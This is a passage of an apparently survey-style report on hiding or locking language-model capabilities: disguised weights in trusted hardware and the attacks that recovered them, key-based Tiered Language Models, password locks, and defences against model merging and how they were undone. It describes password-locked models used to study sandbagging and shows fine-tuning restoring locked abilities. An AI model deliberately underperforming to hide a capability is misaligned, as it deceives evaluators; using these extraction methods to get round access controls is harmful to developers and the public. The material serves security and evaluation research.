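| GPT-2, film reviews | 90.83 | 91.06 | 97.94 |

The accuracies differ by at most 1.59 percentage points. Unlike the attacker in StolenLoRA, the team used no labelled data, so the reconstructions' accuracy on these tasks must have come from the disguised weights. The attack on BERT took under 12 seconds.

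The team also reconstructed a model that outlines growths in medical images, and its output agreed with the original's 98.35% of the time. Two other tests used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with LoRA adapters for drawing jewellery and emoji. The reconstructed emoji model drew the right subject but often changed accessories, backgrounds and outlines. An attacker might accept such errors in pictures, but nobody has measured how similar errors would affect a long technical answer.

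### Why the appeal to a hard problem failed

Wang and colleagues had supported ArrowCloak with a cryptographic argument based on *learning with errors*, the problem of recovering secret numbers from many equations about them. The equations have random coefficients, and each result includes a small random error. The calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. If there were no errors, ordinary algebra would reveal the secret numbers, but cryptographers have long believed that the errors make the problem hard, and they have built encryption systems on that belief.

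The team rewrote the relation between the public and disguised weights in this form, with the key to the disguise as the secret and the small changes from fine-tuning as the errors. They concluded that undoing the disguise must be a hard problem too.

But a problem can have the same form as a hard problem and still be easy. Factoring is hard for very large numbers, for example, but not for 15. To prove that breaking ArrowCloak is as hard as solving learning with errors, one has to show that any efficient method for breaking ArrowCloak would also solve learning with errors. Wang and colleagues argued in the other direction. At best, they showed that someone who could solve learning with errors could also break ArrowCloak, which leaves open whether there is an easier way to break it.

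Liu and colleagues found other faults. The rounding that turns the weights into whole numbers does not preserve the equation. The learning-with-errors problem also requires random coefficients that are independent of the errors, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the private weights. Chiang and colleagues had separately published another objection to the argument at the end of July, but had not tried to recover any weights.

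To support their argument, Wang and colleagues checked whether the changes from fine-tuning follow a bell curve, as the errors in the hard problem often do. Liu and colleagues repeated the check on the models they attacked. The changes passed in all 73 protected layers of BERT but in only one of 48 in the image classifier. The attack succeeded on both models, so passing the check did not protect BERT.

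The attack proved that ArrowCloak could be broken. These faults in the argument could not prove that on their own, because a scheme can be secure even if its designers' proof is wrong.

### More secret columns, more work

An obvious fix is to mix in many secret columns instead of one. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT, whose matrices allow at most 768 independent secret columns. The middle column of the table below shows the TEE's extra arithmetic as a share of the arithmetic it would do if it performed all the protected multiplications itself. These shares are based on the team's operation counts, not on measured running times.

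| Secret columns | TEE's extra work | Reconstruction gives the original's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original ArrowCloak) | 0.2% | 99.54% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 95.53% |
| 128 | 25% | 90.02% |
| 256 | 50% | 74.43% |
| 512 | 100% | 48.05% |

With 512 secret columns, the reconstruction agrees with the original no more often than random guesses would, which is about half the time on a task with two answers. But the TEE then does as much arithmetic as it would without the graphics chip. When the TEE does half that much arithmetic, the reconstruction still gives the original's answer about three-quarters of the time.

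### A weakness shared by ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO

LoRO, presented at the NeurIPS conference in late 2025, had taken a similar approach to ArrowCloak. It adds a mask that changes every number in the matrix but is built from a few secret columns, so the TEE can subtract its effect with little computation. Xiong and colleagues reported that their model took only 1.49 times as long as normal to answer with LoRO.

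In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that LoRO, ArrowCloak, TSQP and four other published schemes disguise their weights with the same few operations. Any efficient combination of these operations can be written as

disguised weights = (W + S + L) D Π

S changes a small fraction of the individual numbers. L is a mask built from a few secret columns, D scales the columns and Π shuffles them. A designer can apply these operations in any order and as often as the TEE's capacity allows, and the disguise will still have this form. An attack on the general form therefore works on every scheme in the family.

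All four operations share the fault of preserving a column's direction, at least in part. S leaves most of the numbers in a column unchanged. L hides only a few of the many dimensions in which a column can point. D and Π do not change directions at all, as ArrowMatch had already shown. In each case, enough of the direction remains for the public copy to be useful.

Zhou and colleagues attacked five of the schemes and the general form, using models from 86 million to 1.54 billion parameters. They allowed the attacker to obtain labels for up to 1% of the original training data by querying the device. These are average accuracies over ten combinations of model and task:

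| What the attacker has, besides the public model and the labelled data | Accuracy of the attacker's model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.51% |
| Weights disguised by LoRO | 90.63% |
| Weights disguised by TSQP | 90.53% |
| Weights disguised by ArrowCloak | 90.33% |
| Weights disguised by all four operations | 89.97% |
| Weights without a disguise | 91.11% |

The first row is the right baseline because it shows the result from the labelled data without any weights. The disguised weights added between 27.46 and 28.12 points to that, and removing the disguise would have added at most another 1.14. Zhou and colleagues reproduced only how each scheme transforms its weights, not the complete systems, and ran each test once. Neither limitation is likely to explain a gain this large and consistent.

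Changing the disguise often makes the module more vulnerable to this attack. Each change gives the owner another disguised version of the same weights, and the owner can learn more from the versions together than from any one alone.

### The size of the models tested

The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and nearly all of them choose from a fixed list of answers. None of these studies reconstructed a module for an open-ended skill like finding software vulnerabilities. A module that teaches a model a large new subject might change the weights more than a film-review classifier does, and so resemble the public copy less. Liu and colleagues' results offer slight evidence for this. Their image classifier, which they fine-tuned in much larger steps than the two language models, gave the least exact reconstruction. But it also had a different design, so the larger steps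 may not be the reason.

Size alone is unlikely to protect a model. Liu and colleagues predict that ArrowCloak's repeated ingredient becomes easier to detect as matrices get wider. Saini and colleagues attacked much larger language models through a different flaw, which doesn't depend on a public copy. Some systems add secret noise to hide the data that pass between the TEE and the graphics chip. Computing the effect of fresh noise every time is slow, so the TEE may prepare a small stock in advance and keep mixing new noise from it. The mixed noise is much less random than it looks, and someone who observes enough of it can learn what the stock contains.

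Saini and colleagues attacked a version of TransLinkGuard that takes this shortcut and recovered the secrets of one layer of Meta's LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes. They report that the attack also works on models of up to 405 billion parameters. Even a developer with a completely private model would be exposed to it.

### Stronger disguises

After breaking the old schemes, Zhou and colleagues designed a new one that mixes columns with each other and rows with each other, so that no exposed column corresponds to a single private one. The attacker's model fell to an average accuracy of 62.23%, about the same as without the weights. In the team's prototype, one block of BERT took 903 milliseconds with the new scheme, similar to the 923 milliseconds with ArrowCloak. In both cases the graphics chip accounted for only about five or six milliseconds, and nearly all the rest was spent disguising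 the data, moving it and correcting the results.

However, the team tested the new scheme only against their existing attack, which they had designed for the old schemes. They acknowledge this and make no general claim of security. ArrowCloak also did well against the attack its designers had in mind. The results varied around the average, too. On one film-review test, the attacker's model was 66.94% accurate, compared with 51.17% without the weights, but each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance.

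GroupCover, an older scheme, mixes columns more heavily, which gives the TEE much more work. It groups columns for mixing by similarity. Zhou and colleagues suspect that an attacker could use the public copy to help guess the groups, which would make even this heavier mixing less secure than it appears.

*Amulet* makes a much stronger claim. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, multiply each weight matrix on both sides by random matrices, here called Q and S. The input reaches the layer already multiplied by Q, which cancels:

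(XQ)(Q⁻¹WS) = (XW)S

The result is the correct one multiplied by S, and the next layer's disguise cancels S. The TEE therefore does not need to correct anything between layers. It disguises the input, the graphics chip runs the whole model, and the TEE restores the final answer. Each layer's input also gets new random masks for every query.

Mao and colleagues argue that Amulet's disguised weights contain no information about the original ones. If they are right, neither unlimited computing power nor a public copy would help an attacker. They prove the claim for individual layers and argue more briefly that it holds for the whole model. The second step deserves the closest scrutiny, because ArrowCloak looked secure when its columns were considered one at a time but failed when attackers considered them together. None of the attacks described above targeted Amulet, so the claim currently rests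 on its designers' proof.

A model protected by Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to answer as an unprotected one, but was still eight to nine times as fast as one run entirely inside the TEE. Protected models also need more storage, and the largest image classifier grew from 223 to 677 megabytes. The tests covered 12 models, the largest of which was GPT-2-xl, with about 1.5 billion parameters.

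These times exclude preparing fresh masks, which the device can do while idle. For the smallest GPT-2, this preparation took 0.72 seconds per query on a laptop. The team used the model to classify texts, which takes one pass per text, but a chatbot makes a separate pass for every token it writes. If every pass needed new masks, a 500-token answer would require six minutes of preparation.

### Keeping the module inside, or protecting the graphics chip

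When only a capability module is secret, the developer can leave the base model undisguised on the graphics chip and keep just the module in the device's trusted execution environment (TEE). A set of LoRA adapters may well fit there. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this defence is already common but slow, because data have to pass so often between the TEE and the rest of the device. The paper proposes shielding only the adapters that would help a thief most. A developer who used this method to withhold a dangerous capability would need to know how much of that capability the unshielded adapters reveal.

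The data passing in and out of the trusted execution environment (TEE) also need protection, because Xie and colleagues used such data to copy a text classifier's adapter almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues' system, TEESlice, keeps small private slices of a model in the TEE and encrypts the data that leave it. TEESlice requires retraining the model, and in Mao and colleagues' tests it took roughly two to three times as long as Amulet.

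The remaining option is to extend the protected area to the graphics chip itself. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support *confidential computing*, which isolates the work on the chip from the machine's owner and lets the developer verify the chip remotely. The weights then don't need to be disguised, so attacks on disguises don't apply. Zhou and colleagues exclude these chips from their study. A hospital or bank with its own servers could buy them, but Liu and colleagues note that mature support is mostly limited to recent Nvidia server chips, which rules out phones and most laptops.

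Researchers are trying to bring similar protection to phones. *ASGARD* extends the TEE on existing Arm chips to their built-in AI accelerator with almost no slowdown. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses Arm's TrustZone for language models. Keeping weights in protected memory makes the model faster but takes up memory, so the system has to balance the two.

All of these designs depend on the hardware not leaking secrets. Studies in this field assume that it doesn't, and mostly leave out *side channels*, which are clues, such as memory traffic, that leak from a working chip. Zhou and colleagues list several earlier attacks that recovered weights through side channels, including HyperTheft, which worked against models shielded by a TEE. An owner has the device at home and can keep trying for years. If someone finds a flaw in the chip during that time, the developer may be unable to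 fix it remotely.

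## One set of published weights with a secret key: Tiered Language Models

A developer cannot rely on special hardware to protect published weights, because anyone can copy them to an ordinary computer. To publish the whole model but withhold some of its capabilities, the developer has to build the restriction into the weights.

### Passwords in the prompt

The simplest way to lock an ability is with a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They did this to learn whether safety testers could uncover an ability that ordinary prompts fail to bring out, not to sell access. The password let them measure the locked ability at full strength.

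Fine-tuning easily recovered the locked ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single correct example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when the team had locked each with a different password.

When the team had no good examples and could only mark the model's answers right or wrong, training by trial and error still recovered most of the programming ability. It worked less well for mathematics, because the locked model imitated a model so bad at mathematics that there were few right answers to reward.

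These locks were weak because the ability was still in the weights. Training had only added a rule about when to use it, and a few examples can undo such a rule. In a toy task with models of 18 million parameters, locks built in from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to break. Larger models were no safer. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, restored full performance in password-locked models of 70 billion parameters by training on one correct demonstration.

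Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, had meanwhile proposed using a password for real access control. Their key is a string of ten random tokens that an authorised user puts in the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes a conversation. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model learned to answer medical questions with the key and refuse them without it, and did so as intended in 99.8% of tests. In a second experiment, the key protected facts about 20 invented authors, and the same model answered or refused as intended 94.75% of the time.

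The team's only attack was guessing the key. They tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁵ possible keys, so nobody would expect a guess to succeed. The team did not report trying to remove the lock by fine-tuning, which is how Greenblatt and colleagues had broken their own.

### A key that moves parameters

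El Feghali and colleagues proposed Tiered Language Models in June 2026 to avoid keeping the secret in the prompt. Everyone downloads the same weights. Users who run them unchanged get the *public configuration*, an ordinary language model. The key is a list of swaps, each between two small pieces of the model. Making all the swaps produces the *keyed configuration*, which has the same numbers in different places and an extra capability.

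The public configuration is the base. Every user's copy contains the withheld module's parameters, and the developer withholds only the instructions for arranging them.

The key is a set of swaps, each of which exchanges two attention heads or two neurons in different layers. An attention head relates the tokens in a text to each other, and a neuron is the smallest unit of a feedforward network. In the model with 180 million parameters, the key consists of two head swaps and 878 neuron swaps, which together move about 5% of the parameters. Making the same swaps a second time restores the public configuration.

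The pieces have to move to different layers for this to work. A layer adds up the contributions of its neurons, so reordering them within the layer doesn't change the result. (Some developers use secret reorderings of this kind to stop people merging their models.) A neuron moved to another layer receives different inputs and feeds its output into a different stage of the calculation, so the model behaves differently.

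Swapping parameters in an ordinary model makes it perform worse. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the parameters in Qwen-3-8B, a published model from Alibaba, its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 74.7% to 50.8%, where guessing would earn 25%. A developer therefore can't add a key to a finished model and has to include both configurations in training from the beginning.

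### Two stages of training

In the first stage, the model learns from public text in both configurations. Call the parameters that the key moves S and all the others R. The gradients that adjust them are

for S: ∇ℓ(keyed)

for R: ½∇ℓ(public) + ½∇ℓ(keyed)

where ℓ is a configuration's prediction error on the text. Both configurations use all the parameters, but the public configuration's errors never change S. Training can reduce those errors only by adjusting R, so the public configuration comes to depend mainly on R and to tolerate whatever values S happens to have. GRAM's designers relied on the same principle when they controlled which texts could change which weights.

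After this stage, both configurations can write general English and neither has the private capability. The second stage adds it:

| Stage | Training text | Parameters the key moves (S) | All other parameters (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Joint pretraining | Public | Learn from the keyed configuration's errors | Learn from both configurations' errors |
| 2. Private fine-tuning | Private, with public text as a check | Learn the private data through the keyed configuration | Stay frozen |

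The public configuration still contains S, in its original positions, so changing S could disturb it. The second stage therefore minimises

ℓ(keyed, private data) + β × drift

Drift measures how far the public configuration's predictions on public text have moved since the end of the first stage. The developer chooses β, which was 0.1 in these experiments. A larger β changes the public configuration less but also lets the keyed configuration learn less.

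The method extends to several tiers. Each tier has its own key, which moves its own 5% of the parameters, and a user in the third tier applies the first three keys together. The first stage trains the public configuration at every step and the keyed ones in rotation. The second stage adds the private data one tier at a time, with an added penalty for damaging what earlier tiers have learned. El Feghali and colleagues built a three-tier model with 180 million parameters and taught it German, then Turkish, then Spanish. The model retained the earlier languages through the later training, and its error on public text barely changed.

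The tiers are nested, so each one includes everything below it. This suits an organisation with levels of security clearance. It suits a developer less well if some customers need virology and others need cybersecurity, because customers given the subject in the higher tier also get the other one. GRAM's switches allow any combination of subjects.

### What the key unlocked

The models were too small to have dangerous capabilities, so the team used three harmless substitutes, the first of which was Spanish. They fine-tuned the 650-million-parameter model on four billion tokens of Spanish text. The keyed configuration steadily improved at predicting Spanish, while the public configuration did not improve, and both remained as good at English as before. Given the start of a Spanish sentence about the capital of Spain, the public configuration repeated fragments of the prompt. The keyed one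 completed the sentence in fluent Spanish, describing the capital as one of the cities in the province of Madrid.

The second substitute was instruction following, with another language model judging the answers. The keyed configuration's win rate rose from about 50% to over 85% within 500 training steps, while the public configuration's fell from the same level to about 15%. The two rates add up to roughly 100%, so the judge was probably comparing the configurations with each other. If so, the public configuration's win rate could have fallen just because the keyed configuration improved, without its own answers getting worse.

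For the third, the team invented 400 people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. They wrote a four-sentence biography of each person, arranged the sentences in all 24 possible orders, and trained the 180-million-parameter model on the resulting 9,600 texts. Given three of the sentences, the keyed configuration completed the fourth correctly for all 400 people, while the public configuration did so for none.

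### What the key costs

The team trained its main models in two configurations at every step, which roughly doubled the computation needed for pretraining. In a separate test at 180 million parameters, they trained the keyed configuration only once every 20 steps. This added only about 5% to the computation, and the keyed configuration learned Spanish almost as well afterwards. The public configuration also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same error.

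For the smaller model, the key could take up as little as 5.85 KiB, compared with 3 MiB for a LoRA adapter that learned Spanish about equally well. The key is smaller because it stores only positions, while the adapter stores new parameter values. The 5.85 KiB is a calculated minimum, and the team's key files are larger because they list each swap as text. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the team calculates that the key would take up about 266 KiB and the adapter 1.9 GiB. On a data-centre chip, applying a key takes about 1 millisecond for the smallest model and 41 milliseconds for one with 30 billion parameters.

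### Three attempts to get in without the key

El Feghali and colleagues attacked the model that had memorised the biographies. They first assumed that an attacker had obtained half of the private data, so they fine-tuned the public configuration on 200 of the biographies. The model soon learned those 200 perfectly, but even after 100 passes through the data it recalled nothing about the other 200, which were stored in the same weights. Two models with no earlier training on the biographies got the same results.

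In the second test, the attacker knew part of the key. For each fraction of the key, the team applied 100 random selections of the correct swaps. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps, then rose steeply.

The third test looked for traces of the key in the weights. After private fine-tuning, the neurons that the key moves tended to have smaller weights than their neighbours, so the attacker picked the neurons with the smallest weights. The team gave it some help, including the exact number of pieces to look for. In the biography model, the attack's F1 score, which combines the share of its picks that were right with the share of moved neurons it found, was about 54%, compared with about 5% for random picks. In the three-tier model, the best attack on heads and neurons together scored 41%.

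This reveals which pieces move but not where they go. An attacker who had identified all 1,756 neurons in the smaller model's key would still have to pair them correctly, and the number of possible pairings has more than 2,400 digits.

A huge number of possible keys is necessary for security but doesn't guarantee it. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet people solve such ciphers for fun by using letter frequencies to work out the replacements. The sizes of the weights are a similar but much weaker clue.

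El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof, and they warn against reading the partial-key results as a guarantee. They did not test an adaptive attacker, who would study how the lock works and combine several sources of information, and they leave such attacks to future work. They also did not report whether a user who legitimately holds the first tier's key can unlock the second tier more easily.

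Other researchers can investigate these questions without stealing a key. *TLM-70M*, McGill-NLP's download page for one of its models, provides the key alongside the weights and lists eight models with 20 to 650 million parameters.

### Whether biographies can stand in for virology

The biographies make a clean test because they are unrelated. Knowing one invented person's salary doesn't help anyone work out another's, so if the fine-tuned model had recalled any withheld facts, they could only have come from the locked parameters.

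Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had used the same design to examine unlearning. They trained "unlearned" models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then tested them on the others. This recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining. On invented birthdays taught by fine-tuning, it recovered less than 35% for two of the three unlearning methods.

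So a test that uses facts taught by fine-tuning may make a defence look stronger than it is. This objection is weaker for Tiered Language Models, which always learn their private data by fine-tuning. But Deeb and Roger also caution that failing to recover a fact does not prove that the weights have lost it. The biography model still contained the withheld facts, since every one could be retrieved with the key. The experiment shows that one attack could not recover them, but a different attack might.

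A subject like virology is different because its parts are connected. Someone who studies half of it can work out some of the rest and learn the remainder faster. For this reason, Deeb and Roger say their design cannot assess a broad skill such as programming, which is hard to divide into two halves that share nothing.

The difference also weakens El Feghali and colleagues' comparison with password-locked models. They contrast their result with how easily those locks were broken, but Greenblatt and colleagues had mostly locked skills. One example of good programming may restore a general habit of programming well, whereas no number of examples will reveal a stranger's salary unless the model can already retrieve it. A fair comparison would require attacking both locks while they protect the same capability.

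Researchers could run a better test with the Spanish model by checking whether its public configuration learns Spanish faster than a similar model never trained on Spanish. The team did not report this experiment. The biography test weakly suggests there is no such advantage, because all three models memorised the first 200 biographies at similar speeds.

### Sharing a key and taking it back

A secret protects a capability only until someone shares it. In *Locket*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) list credential sharing among the attacks that a scheme for selling individual features must withstand, and judge that all four password-based schemes they reviewed fail. Locket itself has no secret to share, but it works only while the provider runs the model, because the provider's server checks who each user is and attaches refusal adapters for the features that user has not paid for.

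Tiered Language Models are for the opposite situation, in which everyone has the weights. El Feghali and colleagues say that real use would require careful key management, but they do not explain how a developer could cancel a key. The design suggests that cancelling one would be very difficult, though they did not test this. A key is only a few kilobytes, so it can be sent by email, and whoever receives it can download the public weights and use the withheld capability offline. An authorised user could also apply the key and share the rearranged weights, so the capability could spread even if the key never left its owner's computer.

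Everyone in a tier also needs the same swaps, because the developer trained the model only for those swaps. A leaked key therefore wouldn't identify who leaked it. Replacing the key would mean choosing new swaps, which would apparently require new pretraining, and the old key would still work on every existing copy of the old weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by an AI company that favours publishing models, acknowledges that release is irreversible.

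A leaked key to a paid feature costs the developer some sales, but a leaked key to a virology capability could permanently give that capability to everyone who has the weights. A single careless, bribed or hacked laboratory could cause such a leak.

Encryption lets different users have different keys. *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing model, finds the neurons that matter most for each task, and encrypts them with a standard cipher. A user's key depends on attributes such as being a licensed hospital, and it decrypts only the neurons for permitted tasks. In the paper's tests, accuracy fell below 25% on forbidden tasks and dropped by less than two percentage points on permitted ones. The developer can change a user's permissions by exchanging a few bytes, without sending the model again.

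SECNEURON also has security proofs, which Tiered Language Models lacks. The proofs cover the encryption, including attempts by users with different partial permissions to pool their keys. They do not show that the neurons a user can still decrypt are useless for a forbidden task. Some neurons serve several tasks, and a user with permission for any one of those tasks can decrypt them. The paper also excludes collusion by users who have permission for everything. Withdrawing a permission presumably has the same limit as cancelling a key, because a user who has saved the decrypted neurons can keep using them.

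## Published models altered so that they cannot be merged

The key to a Tiered Language Model is supposed to control who can use a published capability. Many developers want a more modest restriction, which lets anyone run their published fine-tuned model but not merge it with other models.

Merging can only combine weights that a user already has. Someone with the base model and a maths module cannot get a virology module by merging, because none of their weights contain it. Merging is a risk when a developer has released modules to different people, or when modules have leaked. If a hospital has the virology module and a security firm has the cybersecurity module, someone who obtains both files can try to combine the two capabilities in one model.

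Merging adds less than it may seem even for this person, who could run the two models side by side and ask each about its own subject. It helps if they want one model to use both skills on the same problem, or want to sell the combination as their own work. Most of the research is about the second case.

### Adding two skills together

A real model has billions of weights, but three are enough to show the method. Suppose one developer fine-tunes a base model for maths and another fine-tunes the same base for programming:

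| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Maths | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Programming | 2.0 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Merged | 2.4 | 0.7 | 3.2 |

The maths model's weight difference is (+0.4, 0, +0.1), and the programming model's is (0, −0.3, +0.1). The last row adds both differences to the base:

W(merged) = W(base) + λ(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂), with λ = 1

In the merged model, the first weight has the value needed for maths and the second has the value needed for programming. The third weight is too high, because both developers raised it by 0.1 and merging adds both increases. Setting λ to ½ would correct the third weight but halve the two useful changes.

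*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced this way of combining skills by adding weight differences. The resulting models were good at all the tasks involved, and sometimes better than the separate models. By early 2025, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted nearly 30,000 merged models, according to *Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025).

The addition makes sense only if each weight has the same function in both models. Models fine-tuned from a common base usually meet this condition, because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. Models trained separately from scratch generally don't, even if they have the same design.

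### When merging fails

If the programming developer had lowered the first weight by 0.4, the two changes would have cancelled, and the merged model would have lost that part of both skills. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, give a striking example of such interference. They merged two published specialists, one for maths and one for programming, both built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. These are the scores, in per cent:

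| Model | School maths | Competition maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths specialist | 83.8 | 53.6 | 34.1 |
| Programming specialist | 82.4 | 41.4 | 59.8 |
| Plain average of the two differences | 23.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 |
| Average with Lee and colleagues' repair | 82.4 | 30.2 | 51.2 |

The plain average is worse than either specialist at everything. Removing small changes from the average when the specialists disagree strongly restores its ability at school maths and most of its ability at programming. But the repaired model is still worse at competition maths than the programming specialist, so a great deal of the specialised skill is lost.

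Lee and colleagues can often predict such failures from the weights alone, by measuring how much of the models' weight changes would cancel out when averaged. Seven of the 22 merges they studied performed far worse than the base model. With this score, they flagged five of the seven and none of the harmless merges. They then correctly predicted the outcomes of 12 of 14 further merges before evaluating them.

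At a fixed learning rate, their score also grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, so four times as much text would about double it. In one test, they trained one model on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts. Further training at a higher learning rate made each model better at its own subject but ruined the merge. A module that teaches a large, unfamiliar subject may therefore be harder to merge than the lightly fine-tuned classifiers used in many experiments.

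Merging many modules at once is harder still. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, took LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B from a public collection and merged them in 25 random groups of eight. Only one group stayed within 10% of the original adapters' performance. In about two thirds of the groups, the worst loss was more than 30%.

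Cao and colleagues conclude that failure depends on which tasks are combined and hardly at all on the merging method, which seems too strong as a general rule. Changing the method raised the school maths score of Lee and colleagues' merged pair from 23.0% to 82.4%, and a survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), reports that a pair may merge well with one method and badly with another. The survey also reports that many merging methods lost much of their apparent advantage in tests that required a merged model to use several skills together, the ability that would make it more useful than two separate models.

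An attacker would probably gain little by collecting dozens of modules. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the improvement comes from the first few models merged. GRAM's modules largely avoid the conflicts that occur between merged models, since each module has its own weights alongside the base model's, and all four worked when switched on together.

### Weights that no longer line up

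Developers can also make merging fail on purpose. They change a model's weights so that the model behaves the same when used alone, but its weights no longer align with those of related models.

Suppose a model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, for a total of 6. A fine-tuned version uses 2 and 3.2, for a total of 6.4. Averaging their weights gives 2 and 3.1, for a total of 6.2, which is close to both. Now suppose the original model's developer replaces 2 and 3 with 20 and 0.3. The model still multiplies by 6, so its users notice no difference. But averaging it with the fine-tuned version now gives 11 and 1.75, for a total of 19.25, which makes the merged model useless.

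Wei and colleagues' PaRaMS, the first defence of this kind, shuffles the neurons within each feedforward block and rescales pairs of attention weights so that the changes cancel. MergeLock, from *Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mixes the attention weights more thoroughly. Developers can give authorised users a key that restores the original weights, but users can pass it on as easily as the key to a Tiered Language Model.

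*Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MergeBarrier, which mixes a model's attention weights and rewrites each feedforward block as a different formula that gives almost the same results. Someone who tries to merge the model without permission then has no ordinary feedforward weights to average.

*Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) presents MergeGuard, which spreads what a model learns over many weights during training, then shifts some of those weights so that they clash with other models' changes. This slightly alters the model's behaviour, and Chen and colleagues report a performance loss of less than 1.5%. After merging, a protected model's accuracy on traffic signs fell from 86.78% to 12.19%, and the accuracy of a protected version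 of Google's Gemma2 on school maths fell from 69.6% to 1.52%.

All four defences rest on the assumption that a free-rider cannot do much training. This matters because a protected model still works on its own, so anyone who downloads it can distil it. None of these changes to the weights would prevent that.

### How the protections came undone

In June 2026, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, tested the defences on ViT-B/32, a public image model. They had eight versions of it, each fine-tuned for a different task, such as recognising car models, handwritten digits or satellite images. They protected one version at a time, merged all eight, and measured accuracy on the protected version's task. Then they repeated the merge after trying to undo the protection. The attacker in this test knows neither which model is protected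 nor how. The table gives averages over the eight tasks, in per cent:

| Protection | Accuracy after merging | Accuracy once the protection was undone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.23 | – |
| PaRaMS | 5.49 | 66.39 |
| MergeLock | 5.10 | 66.39 |
| MergeBarrier | 29.32 | 60.80 |
| PaRaMS, MergeLock and MergeBarrier together | 4.16 | 60.66 |

PaRaMS and MergeLock completely stopped ordinary merging but did little to stop the attack. They failed because fine-tuning changes weights so little that a protected model is still mostly the public base model with its weights disguised. The same weakness exposed the modules hidden on users' devices. Combining three defences did not help, since all three disguise the same public weights.

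PaRaMS could also be undone in language models. Merged Qwen2-7B models averaged 49.10% on tests of instruction following, maths and programming. PaRaMS cut that average to 3.08%, and undoing the alteration raised it back to 48.93%.

MergeLock's designers reported that realigning the weights recovered only about 5% of the original performance, and concluded that recovery was infeasible without data or heavy computation. However, they tested only one realignment method, and it was a weaker one. Li and colleagues defended MergeBarrier by linking the recovery of its feedforward weights to learning with errors, the hard problem that ArrowCloak's designers also invoked. Guo and colleagues avoided that problem by recovering only the attention weights, which was enough to bring the merged model to 60.80%.

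These averages include what the public base could already do. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 42.48% for the same base on a set that shares seven of the eight tasks. So the fine-tuned model contributes perhaps 20 to 25 points of the 67.23%, and the attack on MergeBarrier recovers most of that. Merging also lowers scores when the models are unprotected, since the eight separate models averaged 88.81% on their own tasks.

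### Moving further from the public base

Guo and colleagues also propose a defence, anchor-repulsive fine-tuning (ARF). While the model learns its task, ARF pushes the attention weights further away from the public base, and the developer then disguises them as MergeLock does. With larger changes, the public base is a poorer guide to what the disguise hides. The team compared ARF with MergeGuard, the other defence that starts during training:

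| Protection | Model used alone | After merging | After merging, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.81 | 67.23 | – |
| MergeGuard | 86.31 | 33.97 | 50.56 |
| ARF | 88.11 | 4.63 | 27.42 |

A merged model that scores 27.42% is worse than the untouched base, so the free-rider would have done better to leave the protected model out. For honest users, ARF lowers performance by less than one percentage point.

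MergeGuard's protection was uneven across tasks. On the larger ViT-L/14, the merged model scored 13.35% on traffic signs and 17.08% on handwritten digits, close to what Chen and colleagues had reported for the same two tasks. But on textures it scored 64.70%, compared with 65.69% without protection.

ARF also resisted the attack on ViT-L/14, where the attack reached 29.26%, compared with 84.58% for unprotected models. With a better merging method on ViT-B/32, the attack reached 34.28%. Guo and colleagues also tested ARF on GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B, so it has been tried on a fair range of models, but the attack in these tests is the one it was designed to resist. ArrowCloak and MergeLock also looked strong when they had been tested only against the attacks they were designed to resist.

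### Adapters

These defences suit fully fine-tuned models better than the small adapters that might make up a tiered system. Chen and colleagues exclude LoRA adapters from MergeGuard's threat model, arguing that adapters don't expose their changes in the base model's own parameters and so don't fit ordinary merging. This is a weak reason, because multiplying an adapter's two matrices gives the change to the base model's parameters, and Cao and colleagues merged LoRA adapters in their experiment.

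PaRaMS and MergeLock are hard to apply to adapters. Their paired changes cancel only if the developer can alter all the weights involved, including the base model's, and a developer who publishes an adapter cannot alter the copies of the base model on other people's computers. When Jang and colleagues applied MergeLock to adapters, accuracy fell to about 6% or less before any merging. A modified version of PaRaMS left the adapters working, but they merged as well as unprotected ones.

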